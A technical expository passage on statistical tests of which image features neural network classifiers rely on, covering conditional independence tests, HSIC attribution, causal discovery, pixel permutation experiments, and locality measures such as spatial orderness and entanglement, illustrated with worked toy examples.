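Ten prototypes were the MNIST digits and ten were the Fashion-MNIST garments. Penzel and colleagues first subtracted the average test image from both $u$ and $v$, so the distance is 0 for two images with the same pattern, around 1 for unrelated images and 2 for opposites. They expected the network to rely mainly on the distances to the three and the eight.

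They counted a feature as used if at least two of three tests rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 per cent level. One of the tests was RCoT. Another, cHSIC, is the conditional version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC starts from kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. Penzel and colleagues used a kernel that equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $(F,s)$ and $(F',s')$ come from two randomly chosen images, and $k$ and $l$ are the kernels for features and outputs, then

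$$\mathrm{HSIC}(F,s)=\mathbb E[k(F,F')\,l(s,s')]+\mathbb E[k(F,F')]\,\mathbb E[l(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[k(F,F')\mid F]\;\mathbb E[l(s,s')\mid s]\big].$$

The value is large if images with similar features tend to get similar outputs. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when feature and output are independent. To get a $p$-value for the conditional version, Penzel and colleagues shuffled the recorded features and outputs 1,000 times among images with the same label and compared the original value with those from the shuffled data. Unlike the permutation test of reliance, this test shuffles only recorded numbers and never runs the network on an altered image.

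The remaining test, CMIknn, estimates the conditional mutual information $I(F;s\mid Y)$ from the distances between neighbouring data points. It marked nearly all twenty features as used throughout training. Penzel and colleagues consider this a failure and point to a theorem of Shah and Peters, which implies that every such test gives false alarms for some continuous distributions. But the label here has only two values, and in that case shuffling within each class controls false alarms. CMIknn may have struggled because its formula assumes that the variables have smooth densities, and a two-valued label has no density.

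By majority vote, the network used most of the features in the first few epochs, although the distance to the three became relevant only later. The number of features it used then fell sharply as accuracy rose. After about 70 epochs accuracy hardly improved, but the set of features it used kept changing. By the end, the network had dropped more than half of the twenty features, and the rest were split about equally between digits and garments. The distances to the three, the eight and the six stood out most clearly.

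Penzel and colleagues interpret the decline as the network discarding information that doesn't help with the task. They didn't expect the six, and suggest that they may have stopped training too early. But all twenty distances are computed from the same 784 pixels, so they vary together. A six and an eight both have a closed loop at the bottom, where a three has a gap, so the distance to the six may reflect how closed that loop is. The garments could appear for a similar reason. A three in thick strokes is probably closer to some garments than a three in thin ones. If the network's confidence varies with thickness, its output will then depend on the distance to those garments, even if none of its filters resemble clothing.

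### A feature that the network never reads

A small example shows how the test can go wrong. Let the label $Y$ be a fair coin toss. Feature $A$ equals $Y$, except that it flips with probability 0.2, and feature $B$ equals $A$, except that it flips with probability 0.1. The network outputs $A$ and never reads $B$. Among the cases with $Y=1$, the chance that the output is 1 is

$$P(s=1\mid B=1,Y=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1}\approx0.97,$$

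$$P(s=1\mid B=0,Y=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx0.31 .$$

The output depends on $B$ once the label is known. With any reasonable number of images, the test would reject the null hypothesis, and one would conclude that the network uses $B$, even though shuffling $B$ would not change any output.

Reichenbach's principle still holds in this example. The mistake is in the diagram, which leaves out feature $A$, a cause of both $B$ and the output. The diagram contains only the label, $B$ and the features that are independent of $B$, and $A$ isn't independent of $B$. $A$ can still vary when the label is held fixed.

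Reimers and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. The test, they write, will also pick out any feature that contains a relevant one or is an invertible function of it, so it may find several redundant versions of the same feature. But $B$ is only a noisy copy, which fits neither description. Most features of an image have many noisy copies. For example, a pixel on the edge of a bag is a noisy copy of the pixel next to it.

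The box and cross images avoid the problem because only noise varies within a class, and that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The patterns that the filter ignores therefore have little in common with the one it detects. Penzel and colleagues report that the test also worked under similar conditions, on a small network given 100 random inputs, of which only the first and last helped to identify the class. The test marked 26 inputs as used at the start of training, three during a long plateau in accuracy, and only the correct two from epoch 45 onwards. The other 98 inputs were independent of these two, so none of them could serve as a noisy copy.

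The error also occurs in a real experiment in the same paper. Penzel and colleagues trained two networks to recognise melanomas in photographs from the ISIC archive and tested twelve features, including each photograph's number in the archive. The test marked the number as used in both networks, although neither network receives it. They explain that the archive combines several collections and numbers their images consecutively, so the number indicates which collection a photograph came from. The networks probably respond to something visible that differs between the collections, such as the lighting or the camera, and this corresponds to $A$.

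The COCO results may have a similar explanation. Objects low in a photograph are often closer to the camera, so they appear larger and clearer. The network's output for an object could then depend on the object's vertical position even if the network processed every position the same way.

Penzel and colleagues describe the result more cautiously than the original paper. They say the test can show that information flows between a feature and the prediction, but not whether changing the feature would change the prediction. Even "flow" is a little strong for $B$, since nothing passes from $B$ to the output. A positive result shows that, within a class, the feature is related to something that affects the output. If a melanoma classifier's scores depend on age among patients with the same diagnosis, a doctor may still want to know that, regardless of whether the network detects age itself or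 wrinkles in the skin.

### A perfect classifier gives the test nothing to detect

The opposite error occurs when the classifier is always right and the test uses only its final answers. Every image of a three then gets the answer "three", so the prediction is constant once the label is known. Because a constant is independent of everything, the test would find no used features, although the network must be using something.

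A classifier with a few errors is hardly better. The information that the predictions share with any feature, given the label, can't exceed the uncertainty that remains in the predictions:

$$I(F;\hat Y\mid Y)\;\le\;H(\hat Y\mid Y).$$

For a network that separates threes from eights with 99.5 per cent accuracy, the right-hand side is at most 0.045 bits. Such a network would make about ten mistakes on the roughly 2,000 images of these two digits in the MNIST test set. A researcher using the test would have to infer which features the network uses from what those ten images have in common.

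Continuous outputs solve most of this problem. A network may classify two threes correctly but give one a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.93. If threes with a narrower gap on the left tend to get lower probabilities, the test can detect this relation using all 2,000 images. Penzel and colleagues used such probabilities. In a confident network, probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so the raw scores used to calculate them might preserve more of the variation.

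But even a continuous output must vary within each class. In the suppressor example, the model's score $X_1-X_2$ equals the label exactly, so the test finds nothing, although the model reads both inputs. Suppose the model subtracted slightly too little:

$$X_1-0.9X_2=Y+0.1N$$

The test can detect a suppressor only if the network cancels the noise imperfectly. The leftover noise would then make the score depend on both inputs within each class, and the test could detect both inputs.

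Continuous outputs don't prevent false positives like $B$ and are likely to make them more common, because a more sensitive test also detects weaker relations between unused features and used ones.

### Choosing what to hide at random

In the example with $A$ and $B$, the problem is that $B$ shares causes with the output. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, avoid this by measuring the output's dependence on masks that they randomise themselves. Their method, HSIC attribution, explains one image at a time. It divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and randomly keeps each patch or paints it black, independently of the others. It repeats this masking up to 1,536 times on the same image and runs the network on each version. The score of patch $i$ is the HSIC between the network's output and the patch's mask $M_i$, which is 1 if the patch is visible and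 0 if it is black.

A random number generator chooses $M_i$, so neither the label nor any other patch can influence it. The image stays the same, so there is no need to condition on the label. The common cause principle now correctly implies that the output can depend on $M_i$ only because hiding the patch affects the output.

With masks of this kind, and a kernel for them that Novello and colleagues recommend, the formula for HSIC becomes much simpler. If two random maskings of the image give the outputs $s$ and $s'$, then

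$$\mathrm{HSIC}(M_i,s)=\tfrac14\Big(\mathbb E[l(s,s')\mid M_i=M_i']-\mathbb E[l(s,s')\mid M_i\neq M_i']\Big).$$

This compares the similarity of the outputs when both maskings hide patch $i$ or both show it with their similarity when only one hides it.

Suppose two patches, $A$ and $B$, are both 1 in the image being explained, and black counts as 0. Let the similarity $l$ be 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise. Hiding $B$ never affects the output, so the two averages are equal and $B$ scores 0. Hiding $A$ always changes the output, so $A$ scores $1/4$. The method therefore gives the right answer for both.

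It can still miss a patch that the network uses. If $A$ is 0 in the image, painting it black changes nothing, so its score is also 0. The dark gap between trouser legs would therefore score 0, as with LRP. The choice of colour also matters, as it did when Hahn blanked pixels. In addition, images with about half their patches missing are unlike anything in the training data.

A patch can also matter only in combination with another. Suppose the network computes the exclusive-or of two patches, and both are 1 in the image. The output is then 1 when exactly one of them is visible. Each mask on its own is independent of the output, so both patches score 0. To find such cases, Novello and colleagues calculate the HSIC of both masks together and subtract the two individual scores:

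$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{i\times j}=\mathrm{HSIC}\big((M_i,M_j),s\big)-\mathrm{HSIC}(M_i,s)-\mathrm{HSIC}(M_j,s)$$

For the exclusive-or, this equals $1/8$, so the interaction is visible even though neither patch is important alone. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, which covered an eye and the forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose this photograph as an illustration and note that not every image has strong interactions.

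They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. To check whether it found the important patches, they removed pixels in the order of their scores and averaged the network's output as they went, so a lower value is better. With ResNet50, HSIC attribution reached 0.105 and took 1.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.114 and 8.4 seconds for RISE, an older method that also uses random masks. RISE did better when they instead added pixels to an empty image, with 0.554 against 0.481 (higher is better). HSIC attribution is faster because it runs the network fewer times, which would also make it practical for thousands of digits.

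Masking works for patches but not for features such as symmetry, which no patch contains. To test those features, researchers must return to observing them as they occur.

### Learning the causal diagram from the data

Without randomisation, one can still try to hold more than the label fixed. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply FCI, an algorithm that infers causal diagrams from data, to the network's predictions and a list of features that people have annotated in each image. FCI runs many tests of conditional independence, each holding a different set of features fixed, and finds which diagrams fit the results. It allows for unmeasured causes. An arrow from a feature to the prediction means that the feature is a cause of the prediction. A double-headed arrow means that the two are linked only by an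 unmeasured common cause. An arrow with a circle at its tail leaves both possibilities open.

If the annotations include $A$ and $B$, the algorithm finds that $B$ has no relation to the output once $A$ is known, and draws no edge between $B$ and the output. If they include $B$ but not $A$, it can at most mark $B$ as a possible cause, which isn't wrong but is less informative than one would like.

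FCI can sometimes rule out a feature even when the real cause is missing from the annotations. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images that could contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a rectangle. The label depended only on the vertical bar and the circle, but circles and horizontal bars both made a rectangle more likely. A convolutional network reached 81 per cent accuracy, which the simulation's formulas imply is about the best possible. When Sani and colleagues left the circle out of the annotations, FCI still found, correctly, that the rectangle and the prediction shared a hidden cause and that the rectangle did not affect the prediction.

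It could do so because of the horizontal bar. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would too, since they make rectangles more likely. But once the vertical bar is known, the horizontal bar is independent of the prediction. The two become dependent only when one also knows whether there is a rectangle, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to come from a circle, which does affect the prediction. Breakfast became related to diabetes in the same way in Martin and Haufe's example, once the glucose reading was known.

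With enough images, the test of Reimers and colleagues would wrongly indicate that the best classifier uses the rectangle. By the simulation's formulas, this classifier predicts 1 for 39 per cent of the label-0 images with a rectangle and 34 per cent of those without one. This difference comes entirely from the circle.

On real images, there is no known answer to check against. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87 per cent accuracy, the most stable causes were wing shape and wing pattern. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were three findings from radiologists' reports: collapsed lung tissue, cloudy areas and fluid around the lung. The X-ray result is less reassuring than Sani and colleagues suggest, because they chose control images whose reports mentioned no findings, so all seven annotated findings are absent from every control. The predictions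 of any network that separates the two groups will therefore depend statistically on the findings, even if the network uses something else, such as the brightness of the scan.

FCI also assumes that no annotated feature determines another, but neighbouring pixels nearly do. It further assumes that effects never cancel exactly, which a suppressor violates. The method therefore works better with a few dozen distinct features than with 784 pixels. Sani and colleagues suggest checking its results by editing images realistically and running the network on them, which would again be an intervention.

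### Conditioning on neighbouring features

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, condition on the features most closely related to the one in question. For each feature $X_i$, they select a small neighbourhood $\Phi(i)$ of other features that depend strongly on it. Neighbours here means related features, which need not be adjacent in an image. They then compare two amounts of information about the network's output $s$:

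$$U_i=I(s;X_i\mid X_{\Phi(i)}),\qquad J_i=I(s;X_i,X_{\Phi(i)}),\qquad \mathrm{MCIR}_i=\frac{2U_i}{U_i+J_i}$$

$U_i$ is the information about the output that the feature adds to what its neighbours provide, and $J_i$ is the information that the feature and its neighbours provide together. The score is 0 if the feature adds nothing and 1 if the neighbours alone provide no information about the output.

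If $A$ is in the neighbourhood of $B$, then $B$ adds nothing and correctly scores 0. Feature $A$ adds 0.47 bits to the information in $B$, out of 1 bit in total, so it scores 0.64. The score therefore separates the feature that the network uses from the noisy copy, which the test of Reimers and colleagues could not do.

However, $B$'s score depends on which features are in its neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood leaves out $A$ and is otherwise empty, $U$ and $J$ are equal and $B$ gets the highest possible score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues choose the size of the neighbourhoods by balancing the stability of the ranking against how much dependence the neighbourhoods leave out and how many features they contain. Neighbourhoods chosen this way would probably include $A$, but they may leave out causes that are related to a feature only through the class. A corner pixel is most closely related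 to other pixels in the corner, so its neighbourhood could easily leave out the handle of the bag. If the corner pixel then still added some information about the class, it would get credit even in a network that uses only handles. Holding the true label fixed would prevent this error, but the method doesn't do that.

In an exclusive-or, the two inputs are independent of each other, so a search for related features may not put them in the same neighbourhood. Each would then score 0, even though the model's output depends on both.

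The score also changes with the data, even when the network stays the same. If $B$ flips with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, $A$'s score falls from 0.64 to 0.15. If $B$ is an exact copy, both features score 0, so the scores don't show which one the network reads. Sengupta and colleagues say that MCIR measures statistical dependence, not causal effects. It outperformed other methods most clearly when they added near-copies of features to a dataset, and the results on real data were mixed. Their image experiment used features from inside a trained network instead of pixels. On raw clothing images, the pixels of a sleeve would probably score close to zero, as they would with a restricted shuffle.

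## Shuffling the positions of pixels

Studying how pixels depend on one another requires different experiments from studying how they depend on labels. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) describes a well-known experiment that applied one random permutation of the pixel positions to every training and test image. If the permutation moves the top left pixel to the middle of the frame, it does so in all 70,000 images. The shuffled images look like speckle to a person.

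Ivan trained two convolutional networks of the same design, one on the natural images and one on the permuted images. The design follows VGG16, a deep stack of layers with 3 by 3 filters that ends in fully connected layers. He then did the same with a network that had only the fully connected layers. The table gives each network's highest test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, permuted | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, permuted |
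|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The fully connected network's learning curves were almost identical on natural and permuted images. The convolutional network learned more slowly on permuted images and stayed below the fully connected one throughout training.

### What a fixed permutation keeps

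Suppose the permutation $\sigma$ moves pixel $j$ to position $\sigma(j)$, so that $X'_{\sigma(j)}=X_j$. Every measure of dependence then moves with the pixels:

$$I(X'_{\sigma(j)};Y)=I(X_j;Y),\qquad I(X'_{\sigma(j)};X'_{\sigma(k)})=I(X_j;X_k).$$

The permutation changes only how close dependent pixels are to each other. The corner pixel from the bags and trousers example still carries 0.09 bits of information about the class, wherever it lands. Two pixels that were neighbours on a sleeve still brighten together, though they may now be twenty rows apart. Dependence among larger groups of pixels also survives, with or without conditioning on the label. The best possible classifier is as accurate as before, because it could start by undoing the permutation.

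*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) shows how much of the pixel arrangement a program can reconstruct from the dependence that survives shuffling. The program received randomly cropped pieces of MNIST images, shuffled by a fixed permutation, without information about which pixels had been neighbours. It recovered the layout almost perfectly for 15 by 15 pixel crops ($r=0.995$) and slightly less well for 27 by 27 crops ($r=0.947$).

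A network can also learn to put shuffled pixels back in their original positions if it has the original images to learn from. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) trained networks to do this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that learned only how to combine channels did almost as well as networks that also learned how to mix information between positions.

The fully connected network's results follow from its design. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, and moving the weights along with the pixels leaves the sum unchanged:

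$$\sum_j w_j x_j=\sum_j w'_{\sigma(j)}x'_{\sigma(j)},\qquad w'_{\sigma(j)}=w_j .$$

Training starts from random weights with the same distribution at every position, so rearranging them gives an equally likely starting point. Each training step then changes the original and rearranged weights in the same way. The differences of up to 0.1 points between natural and permuted images are therefore due to chance.

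### What the drop in accuracy measures

A convolutional network trained on permuted clothing images was 4.7 points less accurate than one trained on the original images, and made about 470 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. This difference measures how much it helps a convolutional network, during training, to have dependent pixels close together. It doesn't measure how much a network relies on the dependence itself, because the dependence is the same in both sets of images and the two accuracies come from different networks.

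The convolutional network beat the fully connected one by 3.3 points on the original Fashion-MNIST images but lost by 1.3 points when the pixels were permuted. On CIFAR-10, it won by 29.6 points on the original images and lost by 2 on the permuted ones. The convolutional design therefore helps only when the pixels are arranged in a way that suits it.

The network trained on permuted clothing images still classified 89.6 per cent of images correctly. It may have relied on the dependence between pixels as much as the other network did, or more. We can't tell from its accuracy, because a network could reach a given accuracy by using pixels separately or in combination.

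The drop also has more than one cause, and the experiment doesn't separate them. In a natural image, the nine pixels under a filter often form part of an edge, and a filter that detects the edge in one place can detect it elsewhere. After the permutation, the nine pixels come from unrelated places, and the same edge becomes a different scatter of pixels in each position. Pooling probably adds to the drop, because keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values loses little when the four are nearly equal, but more when they come from different parts of a garment.

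Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of 4 by 4 filters whose weights were spaced four pixels apart. This network reached 62 per cent accuracy on permuted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original design. He suggests that permutation turns local correlations into long-range ones, which wider filters should capture better. This explanation is doubtful because a uniformly random permutation makes any sixteen positions an equally random selection of pixels, whether they are adjacent or spread out. Spacing alone therefore gives a filter no better access to dependent pixels. The improvement may have come from using fewer layers or from how much of the image the shorter stack preserved.

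Ivan also compared which CIFAR-10 classes the networks confused before and after permutation. For the convolutional networks, the correlation between the two patterns of answers averaged 0.87 across the classes. Cats and dogs remained the pair most often confused, which is consistent with permutation preserving the differences between classes. But the correlation includes the correct answers, which are by far the largest numbers in both patterns, so it would be fairly high even if the mistakes had little in common.

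### Shuffling only the test images, or each image differently

One could instead permute only the test images, which would at least test a fixed network. But a fall in accuracy still wouldn't show that the network relies on dependence between pixels. Suppose $X_1$ equals the label, $X_2$ is an unrelated coin toss, and the model outputs the value in the first position. Swapping the two values makes the model wrong half the time, because it now outputs the coin toss. Yet the model uses only one pixel, so it can't rely on dependence between two. A network trained on the swapped data would use the second position and be right every time.

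Drawing a new permutation for each image removes much more, leaving only the collection of brightness values in the image. A classifier can then use how much ink a digit contains but not where the ink is. The brightness at each position still depends weakly on the label and on the other pixels, because any position is more likely to be bright in a digit with more ink.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of measures meant to predict how well networks generalise, compares both kinds of permutation on MNIST using ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, trained on 10,000 images. Depending on the training method and stopping rule, the test error was 1.4 to 2.5 per cent on the original images and 4.1 to 6.0 per cent when all images shared one permutation. When every training and test image had its own permutation, the error was 43.7 to 46.0 per cent.

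| Permutation | Network tested | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One for all images, before training | A new network | Dependent pixels are no longer close together |
| One for all images, at test time only | The original network | Every pixel is in a position where the network expects another |
| A different one for each image, before training | A new network | Only the collection of brightness values remains |

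The large gap between the errors with shared and individual permutations shows how much information a shared permutation preserves. It doesn't show how much of that information comes from single pixels and how much from combinations of pixels, because individual permutations disrupt both. A test of whether networks rely on the dependence between pixels would have to remove that dependence while keeping each pixel's position and distribution of values the same.

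### Measuring how local the dependence is

If nearness is what a fixed permutation destroys, it helps to have a measure of it. Ghosh, Gupta and Motani (2019), in *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness*, propose one that compares neighbouring pixels with pixels two steps apart. Let $q$ be a neighbour of $p$, and let $r$ be a neighbour of $q$ but not of $p$. Spatial orderness is

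$$so=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(X_p-X_r)^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(X_p-X_q)^2\big]}-1 .$$

If brightness changes by an independent random amount at each step, two steps produce twice the average squared difference of one step, so the score is 1. If the average squared difference is the same at both distances, the score is 0. Along a steady ramp of brightness, two steps double the difference and quadruple its square, so the score is 3.

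Correlation between neighbouring pixels would not measure the same thing as orderness. Ghosh and colleagues consider images that each have their own overall brightness, with independent noise added to every pixel. If the variance of the overall brightness is nine times that of the noise, any two pixels have a correlation of 0.9, however far apart they are. Yet the orderness is zero, and applying a fixed permutation to their pixels would make no difference.

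To measure orderness at larger scales, Ghosh and colleagues averaged each small block of pixels into one pixel and recalculated the score. In MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the score was much lower at the largest scale than at the smaller ones. They then disrupted the order at a chosen scale by swapping random pairs of blocks without changing the pixels inside each block.

One test used networks with one, two and three convolutional layers, trained on MNIST images in which blocks of 3 by 3 pixels had been swapped. The table shows by how many percentage points each added layer reduced the validation error, averaged over six runs.

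| Added layer | No swaps | 10 swaps | 30 swaps | 60 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.09 |

After 60 swaps, adding a second layer still helped, but adding a third made the network slightly worse. This is consistent with later layers benefiting from order at larger scales, since they combine information from larger areas. The gain from adding a layer also increased with the orderness of the last layer's feature maps, with correlations of about 0.99. However, each correlation is based on only four values, and the number of swaps affects both quantities.

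The block swaps appear to have differed between images. If so, they also weakened the dependence between the pixel value at each position and the label, so the loss of spatial order may not explain the whole effect. Ivan found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where cutting the images into sixteen patches of 8 by 8 pixels and rearranging them lowered accuracy considerably, even though most neighbouring pixels stayed together.

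### What distant pixels add to nearby ones

Orderness compares pixels two at a time. A stricter test of locality is whether distant pixels still carry information about a pixel once its surroundings are known. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, estimated this for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They took the central pixel as $A$, a square ring of width $r$ around it as $B$, and the rest of the image as $C$, and calculated

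$$I(X_A;X_C\mid X_B)=I(X_A;X_B,X_C)-I(X_A;X_B).$$

Copies and the exclusive-or show how conditional mutual information differs from ordinary dependence, as they did for labels. Suppose we measure it between the outer two of three pixels in a row, given the middle one. If all three pixels are copies, it is zero, even though the outer two depend on each other. If the outer two are independent coin tosses and the middle one is their exclusive-or, it is 1 bit.

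On clean digits, the value was small even for a narrow ring. Hu and colleagues explain that the surrounding pixels almost determine the central one, leaving little uncertainty for distant pixels to reduce. But after a fixed permutation, the ring would contain pixels from all over the image. The pixels most closely related to the central one would mostly lie outside the ring and could add a lot of information about it.

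The result changes when the images are noisy. Hu and colleagues mixed each image $X_0$ with independent noise $Z$, so that $X_t=(1-t)X_0+tZ$. Distant pixels contributed the most when $t$ was about 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, the neighbours are probably too noisy to determine a pixel's value, while the whole image still shows which digit it is. With pure noise, the pixels are independent, so the contribution of distant pixels returns to zero. Ordinary dependence between two pixels has no such peak, because adding independent noise to each can only reduce it.

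Hu and colleagues checked this pattern with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Local models, which use only pixels up to three away in each direction, produced no recognisable digits when used for every step. When a model that uses the whole image handled $t$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and the local models handled the remaining steps, the digits were as good as those of an ordinary diffusion model. Reversing this arrangement made many digits unrecognisable.

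This is good evidence that distant pixels matter most at intermediate noise levels, but the small values for clean images are less certain. Each value is the difference between two neural estimates that both tend to be lower than the true information, so it could be too high or too low. The estimating network also begins with a convolutional layer, which may detect dependence between nearby pixels more easily than between distant ones.

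The calculation leaves out the label, so even a value of exactly zero would not mean that a network can classify digits from small patches. A pixel's neighbours may predict its brightness very well without showing whether it belongs to a 3 or an 8.

### When local networks suit the data

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) includes the label in its measure of locality. The measure, entanglement, comes from quantum physics but can be calculated from ordinary data alone.

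Suppose there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and each pixel is either dark or bright. For every possible image, we can calculate the probability that it occurs with label $+1$ minus the probability that it occurs with label $-1$. If we split the pixels into two groups, we can arrange these differences in a table, with a row for each possible pattern in one group and a column for each possible pattern in the other.

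Any such table is a sum of simpler tables, each formed by multiplying one list of row values by one list of column values. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, finds these simple tables and their sizes $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$. Entanglement measures how evenly the total is spread among them:

$$QE=-\sum_d\rho_d\ln\rho_d,\qquad \rho_d=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sum_{d'}\sigma_{d'}^2}.$$

It is zero if one simple table is enough and $\ln k$ if the total is spread equally over $k$ of them.

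Alexander and colleagues describe entanglement as a measure of dependence between the two groups. They prove that it can't exceed $\ln 2$ if the groups are independent once the label is known, so a higher value implies conditional dependence. A low value doesn't imply independence, however, as two of the small examples show:

$$\text{copy: }\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\ QE=\ln2;\qquad \text{exclusive-or: }\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\ QE=0 .$$

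In the copy example, the inputs are conditionally independent because the label fixes both, but their entanglement is $\ln 2$. Entanglement is zero in the exclusive-or, where a single product describes the whole table, even though each input determines the other once the label is known. Entanglement therefore measures how complicated the connection between the groups is for the networks the theory covers, which multiply their inputs.

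This network combines neighbouring features into small blocks, then neighbouring blocks into larger ones, until one block covers the whole input. Each block passes on only $R$ numbers, where $R$ is the network's width. The relevant splits separate one block from everything outside it. In an image, the blocks are squares made by repeatedly cutting the frame into quarters.

Because so little passes out of each block, the network can't represent data with much more than $\ln R$ of entanglement across any of these splits. Conversely, if entanglement is low enough across all the splits, some setting of the weights fits the data well. Alexander and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is possible if and only if entanglement is low.

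The two parts of that statement use very different thresholds. For a sequence of 1,024 two-valued features, a network of width 1,000 and an allowed error of 0.1 on the paper's scale, the theorem guarantees a good fit if entanglement is below about 0.000008 across every split, and rules one out if it exceeds about 79 across the split into halves. In between, neither result applies. Alexander and colleagues prove that some gap is unavoidable without further assumptions about the data. The theorem also covers only whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them or which pixels a trained network relies on.

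Their experiments used ordinary networks, including a convolutional one, on short recordings of spoken words. They swapped the positions of randomly chosen features, applying the same swaps to every recording in a dataset. As the number of swaps increased, average entanglement rose and accuracy fell. They report that image data also fit the theory. This agrees with Ivan's results, but random swaps change more than entanglement. For example, they also affect whether the same sound looks alike at different moments.

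A better test is to rearrange shuffled features so that dependent ones are close together again. Entanglement takes too long to minimise directly, so Alexander and colleagues repeatedly split the features into two equal groups, keeping the sum of correlations between the groups as small as possible. On the recordings, this sum had a correlation of 0.974 with entanglement.

The convolutional network was 59.8 per cent accurate on the original recordings and 5.5 per cent accurate after a full permutation. The new arrangement raised accuracy to 18 per cent, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. On Semeion, a small set of handwritten digits treated as an unordered list of features, rearranging the features raised the convolutional network's accuracy only from 77.7 to 80.0 per cent, which is close to the variation between runs. A network that uses local attention, another way of combining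 nearby features, improved from 60.9 to 78.0 per cent.

Alexander and colleagues suspect that the accuracy lost on the recordings is related to translation invariance, which means that a pattern has the same meaning wherever it occurs. Their method brings related features together but doesn't ensure that a pattern looks the same in different places, as a convolutional network's shared filters require.

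## Replacing the joint statistics of pixels

This test removes the dependence between pixels while keeping each pixel in its place. It is the opposite of a fixed permutation, which moves the pixels but preserves their dependence.

### Drawing each pixel separately

Take the 1,000 T-shirts among the Fashion-MNIST test images. Collect the corner pixel's values from all of them and deal these values out again at random among the same 1,000 images. Do the same for the next pixel with a new shuffle, continue through all 784 pixels, and then repeat the procedure for the other nine classes. Within each class, every pixel is now an independent draw from that class's values at that position:

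$$\tilde p(x\mid y)=\prod_{j=1}^{784}p(x_j\mid y)$$

Each pixel keeps its distribution within every class, so its mutual information with the label doesn't change. The shuffle removes the pixels' conditional dependence on one another given the label, such as the tendency of two pixels on a sleeve to be bright in the same T-shirts. Ojala and Garriga (2010) used this kind of shuffle in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* to test whether a classifier uses the dependence between features.

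The exclusive-or shows the effect most clearly. In the class labelled 1, the two inputs are always (0,1) or (1,0), so each input is 1 half the time. Drawing each input separately within the class therefore produces all four pairs equally often. The same happens in the class labelled 0, so a model that computes the exclusive-or has only 50% accuracy, the same as chance. The table compares this with the ordinary shuffle, which permutes one input's values across both classes.

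| Example | Error after shuffling $X_1$ across all cases | Error after drawing both inputs separately within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 50% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 50% |
| Suppressor | 50% | 25% |

The ordinary shuffle gives the same error in all three examples. Drawing within classes gives three different errors because it preserves the link between each input and the label. The copy model loses no accuracy, since both inputs are constant within a class.

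The suppressor model subtracts one input from the other and has no interaction term, yet it loses 25 points when they are drawn separately. The subtraction relies on both inputs containing the same noise, and separate draws give them different noise. A rise in error therefore shows that the model's accuracy depends on how pixels vary together, but not that the model computes an interaction between them.

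Drawing pixels separately can also raise accuracy. Suppose three pixels are exact copies of one another, each matches the label 80 per cent of the time, and a model takes a majority vote. On the original data, the three pixels are always right or wrong together, so the model is 80 per cent accurate. When the pixels are drawn separately, their errors are independent, and the majority is right in $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=89.6$ per cent of cases. Real images contain many near-copies, so a network could gain accuracy from this averaging while losing accuracy from broken patterns. Because these effects could cancel, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a network ignores the dependence between pixels.

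One can also keep some of the dependence by shuffling groups of features as units. *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (2016) searches for groupings that leave a classifier's accuracy intact, and treats Ojala and Garriga's test as the extreme case in which every feature is its own group. On one of its datasets, a support vector machine used so few interactions that shuffling most of the data did not affect its accuracy. For images, the natural groups would be patches.

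### First-order, second-order and higher-order statistics

Between independent pixels and real images there are many intermediate steps. First-order statistics describe each pixel separately: its average brightness or, more fully, its whole distribution of values. Second-order statistics add the covariance of each pair of pixels, which is positive if the two tend to be above their averages in the same images. Third-order statistics involve three pixels at a time,

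$$\mathbb E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)(X_k-\mu_k)\big],$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average brightness of pixel $i$, and higher orders continue the pattern. A 28 by 28 image has 784 means, 307,720 variances and covariances, and about 81 million third-order values.

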